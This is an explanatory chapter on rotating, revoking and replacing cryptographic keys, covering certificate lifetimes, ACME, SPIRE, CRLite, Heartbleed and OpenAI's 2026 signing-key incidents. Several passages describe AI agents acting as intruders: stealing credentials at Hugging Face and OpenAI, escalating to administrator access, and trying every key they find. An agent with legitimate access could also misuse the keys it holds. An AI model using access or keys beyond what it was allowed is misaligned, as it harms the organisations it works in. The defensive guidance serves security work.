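Many owners send the CA the same public key when they renew a certificate, some to save work and others because their software does it for them. Ayrey and Leon, writing for the company Truffle Security, found widely used frameworks that reuse keys by design. In the toy RSA example, the new certificate would have later dates but still contain 33 and 3, so the private exponent would still be 7. A thief who learned the 7 last year could download the new certificate from the website and keep impersonating the site.

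In September 2025 Ferry and colleagues found 2,622 leaked keys that still had a valid certificate. They could date the leak for the 1,888 keys that came from GitHub. For 386 of those (about 20%), the newest certificate ran until at least two years after the leak. Public web certificates could last no more than 398 days at the time, so these owners must have got a new certificate for the same key at least 332 days after it leaked.

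An owner can check whether a renewal rotated the key by comparing the public key's hash in the inventory before and after. If the hash is the same, a stolen copy of the private key still works with the new certificate.

### The schedule for public websites

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of public web certificates in three steps. The limit was 398 days until 15 March 2026 and is now 200. According to DigiCert, a large CA, it falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. Apple proposed the ballot. Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 CAs voted for it, five CAs abstained, and nobody voted against it.

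The ballot gives several reasons for shorter lifetimes. The facts in a certificate go out of date, for example when a domain name changes hands. Revocation depends on several parties acting in time, while browsers enforce expiry dates reliably. Shorter lifetimes also make it quicker to abandon a weak algorithm, which looks more important now than it did in 2025. If CAs stopped certifying P-256 keys in early December 2026, some web certificates with such keys would remain valid until late June 2027. Under the 47-day limit, they would all expire in under seven weeks.

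The ballot limits how long a certificate lasts but not how long an owner may keep the same key, so the owner could follow the whole schedule and still be using a key stolen in 2026.

Let's Encrypt, a free CA that issues certificates automatically, is moving faster than the schedule. Its certificates last 90 days by default, and ISRG, the non-profit that runs it, plans to cut this to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 in February 2028 (*Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*). Owners can already request certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six and a half days, but Let's Encrypt has no plans to make these the default (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*).

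### How long a stolen key keeps working

If a thief copies a key at a random moment in its certificate's life, an average of half that life remains. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, 23.5 days for a 47-day one and a little over three days for a six-day one.

These averages assume the owner replaces the key on the day the certificate expires. ISRG suggests renewing after about two thirds of the lifetime, to leave time for fixing problems. Renewing early makes the average window longer, because a thief who breaks in at a random moment finds a newer key. With a 47-day certificate and a new key every 31 days, a stolen key is on average about 16 days old and its certificate has about 31 days left.

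| Certificate lifetime | Average time left if the owner replaces the key at expiry | Average time left if the owner replaces it after two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 398 days | 199 days | 265 days |
| 200 days | 100 days | 133 days |
| 100 days | 50 days | 67 days |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 31 days |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 107 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |

A thief who can choose the moment will do better than average, by waiting for a replacement and copying the new key straight away.

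Larkfield's web server key scored 40,000 in the ranking (400 accounts multiplied by 100 usable days). With six-day certificates and a new key for each one, it would score between about 1,300 and 1,800. That is a big improvement for a company worried about a thief who sells keys or saves them for later.

Shorter certificate lifetimes help much less against a fast intruder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside its systems for about 60 hours, which is less than the average time left on a six-day certificate. They used one stolen credential to become administrators of two clusters within a second, so even a one-hour lifetime would have been far too long to stop them.

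Short lifetimes would have mattered more at OpenAI, where one group of agents stole a signing key on 13 July and another group used it on 19 July. If the server had replaced its key every 47 days and rejected the old one, a key stolen at a random moment would have had an 87% chance of still working six days later. The chance would have been 10% if the server had replaced the key every 160 hours, and zero if it had done so every hour. If the stolen key had been replaced before 19 July, the second group would have had to steal a key of its own.

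### What researchers estimated from real certificates

The best data on shorter lifetimes comes from *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023), which the ballot cites. A stale certificate is still valid although something in it is no longer true. The researchers looked for cases where this left someone else with a working key for a website. They combined 5 billion certificates from the public logs with lists of revoked certificates, domain registrations and daily scans of DNS, the system that turns names into addresses.

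They then recalculated how long each certificate would have stayed stale with a shorter lifetime. The table shows how much the total number of stale days would have fallen.

| How someone else came to have a working key | 215-day limit | 90-day limit | 45-day limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner reported the key as compromised | 44% | 75% | 90% |
| The domain got a new owner | 36% | 87% | 97% |
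| The site left a company that had managed its key | 45% | 75% | 98% |

The results in the first row follow mostly from arithmetic. If every thief had copied a key on the first day of a 398-day certificate, a 90-day limit would have cut the stale days by 77% and a 45-day limit by 89%, almost exactly what the researchers found. The compromises in their data did happen early. Only 1% of those reported came more than 90 days after the CA issued the certificate, and the median compromised certificate had 398 days left. A 90-day limit would therefore have prevented hardly any of these thefts, but the compromised certificates would have expired much sooner.

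More than 65% of the reported compromises in those figures came from a single incident at GoDaddy, which revoked certificates in late 2021 after intruders broke into its website-hosting service. Thefts in general may follow a quite different pattern. The estimate also assumes that nobody renews a certificate for the stolen key, an assumption that Ferry and colleagues showed to be optimistic.

The third row describes a problem that many owners don't think of as theft. A hosting company that manages a customer's certificate usually generates the key itself and may still have it after the customer leaves. In three months of 2022, Ma and colleagues counted 695,000 domains that had left Cloudflare while Cloudflare still had a valid certificate for them. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) makes the same point about hosting platforms more broadly. There is no sign that Cloudflare misused those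 keys, but an intruder who broke into a former supplier could misuse the keys it still had. The customer can't delete the supplier's copy, so an early expiry date is useful.

### The cost of renewing more often

An organisation with 1,000 certificates needs about 917 renewals a year if each certificate lasts 398 days (1,000 × 365 ÷ 398). With a 47-day lifetime it needs 7,766, or about 11,600 if it renews each certificate after two thirds of its lifetime. With a 160-hour lifetime it needs at least 54,750.

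Nobody should do these renewals by hand. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews et al., 2019) reports that webmasters in informal tests often took one to three hours to obtain and install a certificate. At two hours each, 917 renewals would keep one person busy for a year, and 7,766 would take more than eight people.

Automation also fails. If one renewal in a thousand fails unnoticed, the organisation can expect about one expired certificate a year with 398-day lifetimes and eight with 47-day lifetimes. The move to shorter lifetimes will itself cause some failures. ISRG warns that software that renews at a fixed 60-day interval won't work with 45-day certificates. A site using it would show visitors an error for the last 15 days of every 60.

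Expired certificates have caused large outages. In December 2018, about 32 million people in the UK lost mobile data for most of a day when a certificate expired in Ericsson software used by the network O2. Microsoft Teams went down for about three hours in February 2020, also because of an expired certificate. These cases don't show that shorter lifetimes cause more outages. A certificate that someone renews by hand every few years is easy to forget, whereas a fault in a monthly renewal process shows up within a month.

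An outage can also make an owner give up on rotation, as happened at Microsoft before Storm-0558 used the company's 2016 key. The remedy is to leave enough time to fix a failed renewal. Renewing a 47-day certificate after two thirds of its life leaves more than 15 days. The same schedule leaves 53 hours for a six-day certificate, so if renewal fails at six on Friday evening, the site goes down at about eleven on Sunday night. An organisation with nobody on call at weekends should probably choose 45 days over six.

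Replacing keys on schedule also prepares owners for emergency revocations. CAs must revoke some certificates within 24 hours of learning about a problem, so every owner needs a way to replace one within a day. An owner who replaces keys every month has tested that process many times before an emergency.

### Automated issuance, step by step

Most automated renewals of public certificates use ACME, the protocol that Barnes and colleagues specify. It works as follows:

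1. A program called an ACME client generates an account key pair and registers the public key with the CA. This key is separate from any certificate's key, and the client needs to register it only once.
2. The client sends an order listing the domain names it wants in the certificate. It signs this and every later request with the account's private key.
3. The CA replies with a challenge containing a random value. The client has to put the value, combined with a hash of its account key, in a file on the website or in a DNS record for the domain.
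4. The CA fetches the file or the record. If the contents are right, it authorises the account to get certificates for that name.
5. The client generates a new key pair for the certificate and sends the public key in a signed request.
6. The CA issues the certificate, and the client downloads and installs it.

Steps 3 and 4 can be skipped while an earlier authorisation is still valid. Let's Encrypt reuses authorisations for 30 days and plans to cut this to 7 hours by 2028. The industry limit on reuse will fall to 10 days by 2029.

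The new key in step 5 shuts out a thief who has only the old one. But the CA issues a certificate to anyone who can complete the steps, so several other things are also worth stealing.

| What the intruder controls | How the intruder gets a certificate | What limits the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The account key | Orders one for any name that the CA has already authorised | Short reuse of authorisations, and keeping the key in hardware |
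| The DNS records | Answers the challenge from a new account | Letting very few people and programs change the records |
| The web server | Puts the file on the website, or copies each new key | Hardware-bound keys, and a record that limits issuance to one account |

The record in the last row is a DNS entry that specifies which account may order certificates for the domain. The CA/Browser Forum added rules for handling these account limits in June 2026. The record helps only if the account key is kept off the web server. Barnes and colleagues allow the ACME client to run on a separate machine, in which case the web server can generate its own key and pass on only the public half.

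#### Whether the account key matters more

Barnes and colleagues consider theft of an account key more serious than theft of a certificate's key. A thief with the account key can order certificates, revoke existing ones, change the contact details, and replace the account key to lock the owner out.

Some users disagree. One, in the Let's Encrypt forum discussion *Account Key rotation best practice?*, would rather lose the account key than the certificate's key, because opening a new account is easy and a thief with the certificate's key might decrypt traffic. The point about traffic is weak for modern connections, which have forward secrecy. A better argument for the same view is that the owner can see a certificate ordered by a thief in the public logs, but a copied certificate key leaves no trace there.

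Barnes and colleagues are probably right when one account covers many names, but for one website with one account, the two thefts seem about equally bad. An owner with several systems can reduce the difference by using a separate account for each.

#### A permission that doesn't expire

Companies that use DNS challenges often put a credential for changing DNS records on every machine that renews certificates. *DNS-PERSIST-01* (Frank, 2026) describes a newer type of challenge that Let's Encrypt was preparing to launch in 2026, in which the domain owner publishes one permanent record naming the CA and the account. The client never has to change DNS again, so the owner can remove the DNS credentials from those machines.

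But the record authorises the account indefinitely unless the owner adds an end date. Without one, a thief with the account key could order certificates at any time, and the shorter reuse periods wouldn't help. Frank acknowledges that protecting this key becomes "the central concern". The method makes sense for an owner who keeps the account key in an HSM and restricts who can use it, but not for one who keeps it in a file on a web server. A wildcard option extends the permission to every subdomain, and most owners should leave it off.

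### Keys that last an hour

Programs inside a company can replace their keys far more often than public websites do. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a program's certificate, five minutes for a login token, and 24 hours for the CA's signing key.

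SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how a program gets its certificate:

1. A helper program starts on each machine and proves which machine it is on. It can use an identity document from the cloud provider, or a key in the machine's TPM.
2. The central SPIRE server checks the proof and gives the helper its own certificate.
3. The helper generates keys for the programs that should run on that machine, and the server signs certificates for them.
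4. When a program asks for its certificate, the helper asks the operating system which user account is running it and where its file is.
5. If the answers match what an administrator registered in advance, the helper hands over the certificate and key.

With SPIRE, administrators don't have to put long-lived secrets in configuration files. Agents found this type of credential most often at Hugging Face. An old SPIRE key is also useless to anyone who finds it in a backup.

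The machine's identity is now the main target for theft. An intruder who stole a server's cloud identity, as the agents did at Hugging Face, could pass SPIRE's first check and receive certificates for every program registered to the machine. Using a TPM key for that check is safer because the intruder can't copy the key and has to stay on the machine to use it.

SPIRE's server doesn't keep an audit log unless an administrator turns it on. Its CA uses a P-256 key by default, and the built-in alternatives are P-384 and two sizes of RSA, with no ML-DSA. P-384 is the better choice after the reports of December 2026, although a weakness in P-256 would do less damage if the key lasts a day rather than ten years.

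### When the intruder stays

Scheduled replacement works only if the intruder no longer has access to the machine. An intruder who is still there when a new key arrives copies that one too. The total exposure is the time the intruder has access plus the remaining lifetime of the last key copied.

Suppose an intruder is on a server for 90 days and leaves just after copying a new key. With 398-day certificates, the intruder can impersonate the server for up to 488 days in total. That falls to 137 days with 47-day certificates, and to 90 days and an hour with one-hour certificates. Shorter lifetimes remove most of the time after the intruder leaves, but they don't reduce the first 90 days. Refreshing the shares of a split key likewise doesn't stop an intruder who is still in enough of the holders' machines.

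Replacement therefore has to come with measures that shorten the intruder's stay or make the new key harder to copy:

- Rebuild servers regularly from a clean image. A server rebuilt every week can't keep an intruder for 90 days unless the intruder gets back in or has altered the image.
- Generate each new key in hardware. An intruder can still use it while on the machine but has nothing to take away.
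- Replace the credentials that obtain certificates as well. ACME allows an owner to change the account key, but the change is useless if the intruder can read the new one.

After a break-in, the owner should first rebuild the machine, working from a computer that the intruder hasn't reached, then replace the account and DNS credentials, and then replace the certificate's key. If the owner replaces the certificate's key first and the account key a week later, the intruder has a week to order more certificates.

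An AI agent with legitimate access is a harder case because it will also have access to each new key, so rotation does not stop it from misusing keys. The owner has to deny the agent access to both the key and the renewal system, and let it request signatures through a separate service.

### Why root keys can't keep this pace

Replacing a web server's key is easy because the server sends its new certificate to every visitor, and visitors' browsers already trust the CA that signed it. A root certificate is not signed by a higher CA, so replacing a root key means delivering the new public key to every relying party by some other trusted route.

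Getting devices to accept a new public root takes years. Let's Encrypt generated its own root in 2015. In November 2020 it reported that about a third of Android devices in use still didn't accept that root, because their makers had stopped updating them. A CA that replaced its root every 47 days would create about 40 roots in five years, and many devices would accept none of them.

Larkfield's office root is easier to replace because only 1,200 machines need updating. Replacing it every 47 days would still mean more than 9,000 updates a year, and any laptop left unused since the last change would stop working on the network. The new root also has to be on every machine before the old one is removed, and a thief can still use the old key while the two overlap.

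SPIRE can replace its CA key daily because the SPIRE server and its helpers distribute the new public keys automatically. But each helper needs something to trust when it first connects, and a large company may place a longer-lived CA above SPIRE, in which case a long-lived key still exists one level up.

Root owners have to rely on the controls described earlier, such as an offline HSM and several cardholders, but they can limit what depends on the root by giving issuing CAs shorter lifetimes. Larkfield runs every service that accepts its login tokens, so it could publish a new token key each day and have the services drop the old one an hour after the change. A stolen key would then work for about half a day on average instead of the 60 days in the ranking, and its score would fall from 2,418,000 to around 20,000.

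### Private keys that change while the public key stays the same

Cryptographers have designed signature schemes that avoid the delivery problem by changing the private key but not the public key. In *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, Bellare and Miner (1999) divide a key's life into periods. At the end of each period, the owner computes the next private key from the current one, then deletes the current one. Someone who steals today's key can't forge a signature for an earlier period.

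A simplified version works by squaring. Let the modulus be 33 again, and let the private key on day 1 be 5. Each night the owner squares the key and keeps the remainder:

- Day 2: 5² = 25.
- Day 3: 25² = 625, which leaves 31.
- Day 4: 31² = 961, which leaves 4.

Squaring once more gives 16, the public key for all four days. A signature made on day 3 proves that the signer knows a number that becomes 16 after two squarings, without revealing the number.

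A thief who steals day 3's key, 31, can square it to get day 4's key. To get day 2's key, the thief has to find a square root of 31, and there are four: 8, 14, 19 and 25. Anyone can find these by trial when the modulus is 33, but with a modulus as large as those used in practice, finding square roots is as hard as factoring the modulus.

A forward-secure key protects signatures made before a theft, but it doesn't close the exposure window, because the thief can still sign from then on. If Realtek's key had been forward-secure, Windows could have kept accepting the drivers signed before the theft and rejected everything signed later, including Stuxnet's driver. That would have required knowing roughly when the theft happened, which nobody knew.

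*Key-insulated public key cryptosystems* (Dodis, Katz and colleagues, 2002) describes a way to protect future keys as well as past ones. The owner keeps a master key on a physically secure device. The everyday computer does the signing and contacts the device at the start of each period to refresh its key. If each period is a day, a thief who copies the key for day 3 can't compute the key for day 2 or day 4. This protection holds until the thief has copied the keys for more than a set number of periods. A follow-up paper, *Strong key-insulated signature schemes* (2002), also protects against someone who steals only the master key. An intruder who stays on the everyday computer still receives each new key, just as with ACME.

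Certificate systems rarely use either idea, because browsers, CAs and HSMs support only a short list of standard signature algorithms and every relying party would need new software. Bellare and Miner's scheme had long keys, which Abdalla and Reyzin shortened considerably in *A New Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (2000). Both schemes rely on factoring being hard, so a large quantum computer would break them. The owner also has to delete every old key completely, because a thief who finds one forgotten backup could forge signatures for past periods.

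The original reason for these schemes has also weakened. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) argues that registering and publishing public keys is too difficult to change them very often. ACME and SPIRE now do this automatically. A CA key in an HSM that certifies a new everyday key each morning gives much the same protection as a key-insulated scheme, and uses ordinary signatures that relying parties can already check. For old signatures, software publishers can use a timestamping service, which signs a statement of when a signature existed. If a thief later takes the publisher's key, Windows can use the timestamp to tell an older program from a newer one, provided the thief can't get the service to backdate its statements.

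## Noticing a theft, revoking the certificate and replacing the key

Scheduled replacement shuts a thief out eventually, even if nobody knows about the theft. To shut the thief out sooner, the owner has to notice that someone else has the key and then get relying parties to reject the old certificate. Neither is easy, and some browsers ignore most revocations.

### Why a stolen key is hard to notice

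Copying a key leaves the original in place, so the owner has no missing key to notice. Checking signatures doesn't expose the theft either, because the thief's are as valid as the owner's.

Some owners count on Certificate Transparency, the public logs that help with the inventory. But Ferry and colleagues explain that its original purpose was to expose certificates that CAs had issued by mistake or to fraudsters. It works like this:

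1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-final copy to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to publish the entry, and the CA normally puts these promises in the certificate.
3. The log condenses all its entries into a single hash. Anyone who kept an earlier hash can check that the log has only added entries since then and has not altered old ones.
4. Browsers such as Chrome reject a public certificate that comes without these promises.
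5. Owners search the logs for certificates in their names that they did not order.

A thief who uses a CA's key to make a new certificate for shop.example has to log it, or Chrome will refuse it. But a thief who has the shop's own key can use the shop's real certificate, which is public and already in the logs, so the logs stay the same however often the thief uses the key.

### Signals that do work

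The most reliable way to detect a theft is to compare what the owner signed with what relying parties received. Larkfield's login server could record a hash of every token it signs, and the booking service could report a hash of every token it accepts. Any accepted token that is missing from the signing record is a forgery. This comparison can find a single forged token among 40,000, and no one has to decide what counts as unusual behaviour. Microsoft used much the same method to work out that Storm-0558 had its key.

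This comparison requires a signing record that the intruder can't edit, and it detects only theft of the key. If an intruder makes the login server sign a token, the token appears in both lists, so Larkfield would also need to compare its signatures with actual logins. The method hardly works for a website's key, because the relying parties are visitors' browsers, which don't report to the site's owner.

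Decoy keys are a cheaper way to notice a theft. The owner leaves an unused key where a thief would look and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. After a series of attacks on software libraries in March 2026, Docker and the maintainers of Python's package library recommended these decoys, known as canary tokens (The Hacker News, 2026).

Decoy keys should work particularly well against AI agents that try every key they find. Suppose an owner hides four decoys among 136 real keys. A human thief who picks ten of the 140 at random has a 26% chance of hitting a decoy, while an agent that tries them all is certain to hit one. A careful agent might learn to recognise decoys, so they need believable names and some signs of past use. Decoys won't expose a thief who takes one real key and leaves the rest alone.

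The owner can also look for a key in use where it shouldn't be, such as a server's certificate being used to log in from an unfamiliar network, or one laptop's certificate active in two places at once. The State Department caught Storm-0558 this way, but the method produces false alarms, and an intruder working from inside the owner's network may look normal. Someone also has to see the alarm. Since its July intrusion, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a staff member within minutes on any day.

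Sometimes an outsider finds a leaked key before its owner notices. Ferry and colleagues sent more than 4,300 emails to warn the owners of leaked keys, and had received 54 answers by October 2025. Even companies they had identified as the owner with near certainty replied only 36% of the time. Nine of the warnings went through companies' bug bounty programs. Three of those companies asked for a demonstration of the harm, three closed the report without acting, and three dealt with it properly. An owner can do better than most by publishing a security contact and explaining to whoever reads the messages what a private key is.

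### Proving that a key is compromised

Anyone can report a stolen key to the CA that issued the certificate. According to Ferry and colleagues, CAs accept either the private key itself or a message signed with it. The signed message is better because it proves that the reporter has the key without creating another copy.

The owner can get a certificate revoked by asking the CA in writing, but should say why. If the owner gives no reason, the CA records the revocation as "unspecified". Once the owner reports a compromise through the proper procedure, the CA/Browser Forum requires the CA to refuse any later request for a certificate with the same key, so a colleague can't accidentally reuse the stolen key at the next renewal.

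When one CA learns that a key has been compromised, other CAs may never hear about it. Boneff, Ferry and colleagues have proposed public logs of compromised keys that every CA could check.

In *CA/Revocation Reasons*, Mozilla also asks CAs to correct the revocation date if they learn that the compromise happened earlier. Establishing when the key was compromised often takes an investigation, so the date first published on a revocation list may be wrong.

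Few owners of leaked keys get their certificates revoked. Of the 2,622 leaked keys that still had valid certificates in September 2025, Ferry and colleagues found revocations for only 80, and CAs had marked just three of those as compromised. The researchers then sent 2,193 certificates to nine CAs. GitGuardian says the CAs revoked most of them within 48 hours.

### The 24-hour rule

A public CA has 24 hours to revoke a website's certificate after it obtains evidence that someone has compromised the key. Certificates that last no more than about a week are exempt, since they expire soon anyway. For an issuing CA's certificate, the limit is seven days. An issuing CA's key is far more dangerous if stolen, but revoking the CA's certificate also disables every certificate it has signed.

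The 24-hour deadline for revoking a certificate starts when the CA receives evidence that the key was compromised, which may be months after the theft. CAs sometimes miss the deadline. *Let's Encrypt* (2020), an entry in Mozilla Bugzilla's public tracker of CA failures, records that someone submitted proof of compromised keys and got an automatic reply at 07:51 on 5 April. The revocations were dated 08:19 the next day, 28 minutes late.

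Larger delays usually come from customers. Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* concerns certificates that DigiCert had to revoke because of a fault in its checks, not a theft. Several major customers could not replace their certificates within 24 hours, and DigiCert postponed the revocation. One commenter complained that CAs give the same excuses every time.

The 24-hour limit also applies when a CA learns of a proven method that can easily compute a private key from its public key. If someone published such a method for P-256, CAs would have a day to revoke every web certificate that uses the curve, apart from the short-lived ones. Since December 2025, CAs have had to declare that they have a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. But the test can be a discussion around a table, and it may not include revoking customers' live certificates. I doubt anyone knows how well a revocation on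 that scale would work.

### Revocation lists and the retreat from OCSP

The CA announces the revocation in a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file that gives the serial number and revocation date of each revoked certificate, and sometimes the reason. The CA has to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. If a website's key is stolen, the CA has to revoke the certificate and publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the report.

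All the CRLs of the CAs that Mozilla accepts come to about 300 MB, too much for every browser to keep downloading. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) was supposed to solve this by letting the browser ask the CA about one certificate at a time. It has several problems:

- The CA learns which site each visitor is about to open. The query usually travels unencrypted, so anyone on the network can learn this too.
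- The query delays the connection, by about 100 milliseconds at the median in Firefox.
- An old answer stays valid for days. An attacker can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and replay it.

CAs have been giving up OCSP. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its service on 6 August 2025. Cost was another reason, since the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Google's CA postponed its withdrawal to 1 May 2026 for customers who needed more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025). HARICA, a Greek CA, stopped putting OCSP addresses in its web certificates in March, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *HARICA* (2026).

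The industry's rules had already made OCSP optional. In September, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC104* (2026) did the same for the part of a website's certificate that carries the OCSP address. All 21 CAs and all five software makers that voted supported it.

When a browser asks a CA about a serial number that the CA never issued, the CA learns that a forged certificate is in use. DigiNotar's investigators used such queries to count the victims in Iran. CAs lose this way of detecting forgeries as browsers switch to checking a stored list, because those browsers don't send the CA a query.

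### What browsers check now

Firefox checks for revoked certificates using a system called CRLite. Mozilla's *CRLite* explains that the browser downloads a compressed record of all revocations for certificates in the public logs and updates it every 12 hours. This takes about 300 kB a day, a thousandth of the data needed to download every CRL daily.

The compression works because Mozilla knows in advance which certificates Firefox might need to check. Suppose there are 1,000 certificates in the logs and CAs have revoked ten. A small first filter flags all ten, plus about ten valid ones by mistake. Mozilla can test all 1,000 to find the mistakes, so it adds a second filter that separates the revoked certificates from the valid ones among the roughly 20 flagged. Together, the two filters take much less space than a list of serial numbers, and they correctly classify every certificate in the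 set.

Chrome instead uses short lists that Google sends to the browser, mainly to block certificates in emergencies, according to the Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*. Mozilla found that recent lists included about 35,000 of the four million revocations.

| Browser | Where it learns of revocations | How many it covers | Online checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox on desktop | CRLite, since version 137 | All those in the logs, for CAs that CRLite includes | No OCSP for ordinary (domain-validated) certificates since version 142 |
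| Chrome | CRLSets | About 1% | Generally none, though a company can switch on OCSP |
| Edge | CRLSets | Probably about the same as Chrome | Off unless a company switches them on |

The entry for Edge rests on *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022), which is older than the other documents.

If someone steals the key of a small shop's website, Firefox should reject the old certificate within about a day and a half of the report, allowing 24 hours for the CA to revoke it and 12 for Firefox's next update. Chrome may well accept it until it expires. The theft of a CA's key would be different, since Chrome's CRLSets are meant for such emergencies.

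#### When a client can't check

Most browsers that check online whether a certificate has been revoked load the page anyway if they get no answer, which engineers call soft-fail. The policy that turns on online checks in Edge also works this way. But a thief using a stolen website key must already be on the network between the victim and the site, and Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* pointed out after Heartbleed that such an attacker can easily block the check. A soft-fail browser then accepts the stolen key's certificate even if it has been revoked.

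The stricter choice is to refuse the connection, but then a fault at one CA would make all its customers' websites unreachable. A compromise called Must-Staple required the website itself to supply a recent OCSP answer with its certificate. Few sites used it, and Let's Encrypt stopped accepting requests for it in May 2025.

CRLite largely avoids the problem because the list is already on the user's computer. To hide a revocation, an attacker would have to keep blocking updates to the list. But on a computer that never goes online, Edge gets a new CRLSet only when someone installs a new version of the browser.

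Programs other than browsers often don't check for revocation unless an administrator sets it up. Login tokens and SSH certificates don't use revocation lists, so the owner has to remove the signing key from each service's list of accepted keys, or give each SSH server a file of revoked keys.

### What owners did after Heartbleed

The Heartbleed bug gave researchers an unusual chance to see how owners respond when a very large number of keys may have leaked on the same day. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the internet to follow certificates for the million most popular domains. They identified servers that had probably had the bug by the optional TLS features each one supported.

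Researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have stolen. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 28,652 of them (26.7%), and over 87% were still unrevoked.

Owners who replaced a certificate often didn't revoke the old one. The researchers counted 36,781 replacements that looked like a response to Heartbleed, including some for servers that may never have had the bug. In 60% of these cases nobody had revoked the old certificate, so a thief who had its key could have kept using it. About a fifth of those unrevoked certificates had at least two years left before they expired, and some were valid until 2020.

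In another 912 cases the owner got a new certificate for the same key, which gave no protection against anyone who had stolen that key. Zhang and colleagues put this at 4.1% of the replacements, but 912 is only 2.5% of 36,781, so they must have used a smaller total. Reusing the key was normal before Heartbleed, when it happened in up to 53% of replacements. Many administrators sent the CA the same request file again.

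The delays came from people rather than from slow updates to the revocation lists. About 95% of the lists were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them, so the CAs could have added new entries quickly. Revocations also dropped on each of the three weekends after the announcement.

Automated issuance has made replacement far easier since 2014, but it doesn't notify the CA that a key was stolen. In the 2025 data, websites had stopped using over a fifth of the certificates that had passed an offline check. Their owners had moved to new certificates and left the old ones valid, as often happened after Heartbleed.

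### OpenAI's two replacements in 2026

OpenAI had to replace the keys that sign its Mac programs twice in one spring.

On 31 March 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The Hacker News reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that one of the company's automated build jobs downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job had access to the certificate and other credentials used to sign the Mac versions of ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas. OpenAI had let the job select a component by a changeable label instead of an exact version, and had not set a minimum age for new packages.

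OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not get the key, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the job loaded the certificate, but it treated the key as stolen. It hired outside investigators, signed new versions of its programs with a new certificate, and announced on 10 April that it would revoke the old certificate on 8 May, 38 days after the exposure.

In the meantime, OpenAI relied on notarization, in which Apple scans a developer's program and approves it. By default, a Mac won't open newly downloaded software without this approval. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new approvals under the old certificate. It also checked all the past approvals and recognised every one. Larkfield could compare records in the same way for its login tokens.

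The second case came from an attack on TanStack, another set of widely used libraries. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports that malware on two employees' devices took "limited credential material" from internal code repositories. Those repositories contained signing certificates, and OpenAI says the incident affected its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android.

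OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the users' sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It scheduled the Mac certificate to be revoked on 12 June, 30 days after the notice and slightly more than 30 days after the attack.

The certificate that OpenAI replaced in May seems to have been the replacement from April. The April notice lists the first versions of each program signed with the new certificate. The May notice lists the last versions signed with the old one, which are all later than those in the April notice. If both notices refer to the same certificate, its key was exposed within about six weeks. OpenAI had begun to introduce stronger controls after the first attack, but the two devices didn't have them yet.

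#### Whether to wait before revoking

OpenAI waited to revoke the certificate because Macs would then block new downloads and first launches of any program signed with the old key, including legitimate ones. The worry was justified. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user complained that a Mac had moved Codex to the bin and that none of ChatGPT's suggested fixes worked. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's April notice.

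Waiting gives more people time to update first. If half of the remaining users update each week, 25% still have the old version after two weeks and about 6% after four.

The argument against waiting to revoke a certificate is that relying parties still accept the stolen key. OpenAI acknowledged that users could bypass Apple's block, and a criminal who has persuaded someone to download a fake ChatGPT may also persuade them to click through a warning. Notarization is also an Apple system, so it doesn't stop malware signed with a stolen Windows key.

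The first delay seems reasonable to me, because the theft was unlikely and the block on new approvals closed the easiest route. The second is harder to defend, because some credentials had definitely left the company and OpenAI did not rule out that the signing keys were among them. OpenAI did promise in both cases to revoke early if it saw misuse, and it reported none in either notice. An owner in the same position could also base the revocation date on the share of users who have updated, rather than always allowing a month.

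### A response plan for a stolen issuing-CA key

Suppose Larkfield has not yet moved the key of its office issuing CA into hardware, and someone tries to log in with a decoy key stored in the same backup. Larkfield can't be sure that the thief took both keys, but it should assume so. With the CA's key, the thief can make a certificate for any of the 1,200 machines on the office network.

| Hours after the alarm | Step | What Larkfield does |
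| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | Freeze | Stops the CA from signing and disconnects its server without switching it off. Limits important servers to certificates on a known list |
| 1 to 3 | Preserve evidence | Copies memory, disks and logs to a machine outside the office network |
| 3 to 9 | Remove the intruder | Closes the way in, ends all sessions, replaces other exposed credentials and rebuilds affected machines |
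| 9 to 12 | Create a new key | Generates it in an HSM on a clean machine, and certifies it at a root key ceremony |
| 12 to 24 | Replace | Issues new certificates to the 1,200 machines, starting with servers and administrators |
| 24 | Revoke | Publishes the old CA's revocation and removes it from every machine |
| 24 to 72 | Watch | Investigates every attempt to use a certificate from the old CA |

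The known list used in the first hour contains a hash of each certificate that Larkfield's CA really issued. The servers refuse a forged certificate because it isn't on the list, even though its signature is valid. The list must come from a record the intruder could not have edited. Against an AI agent, the first hour matters more than the other 23 hours, so Larkfield should prepare the change to the servers in advance as a single command and practise it.

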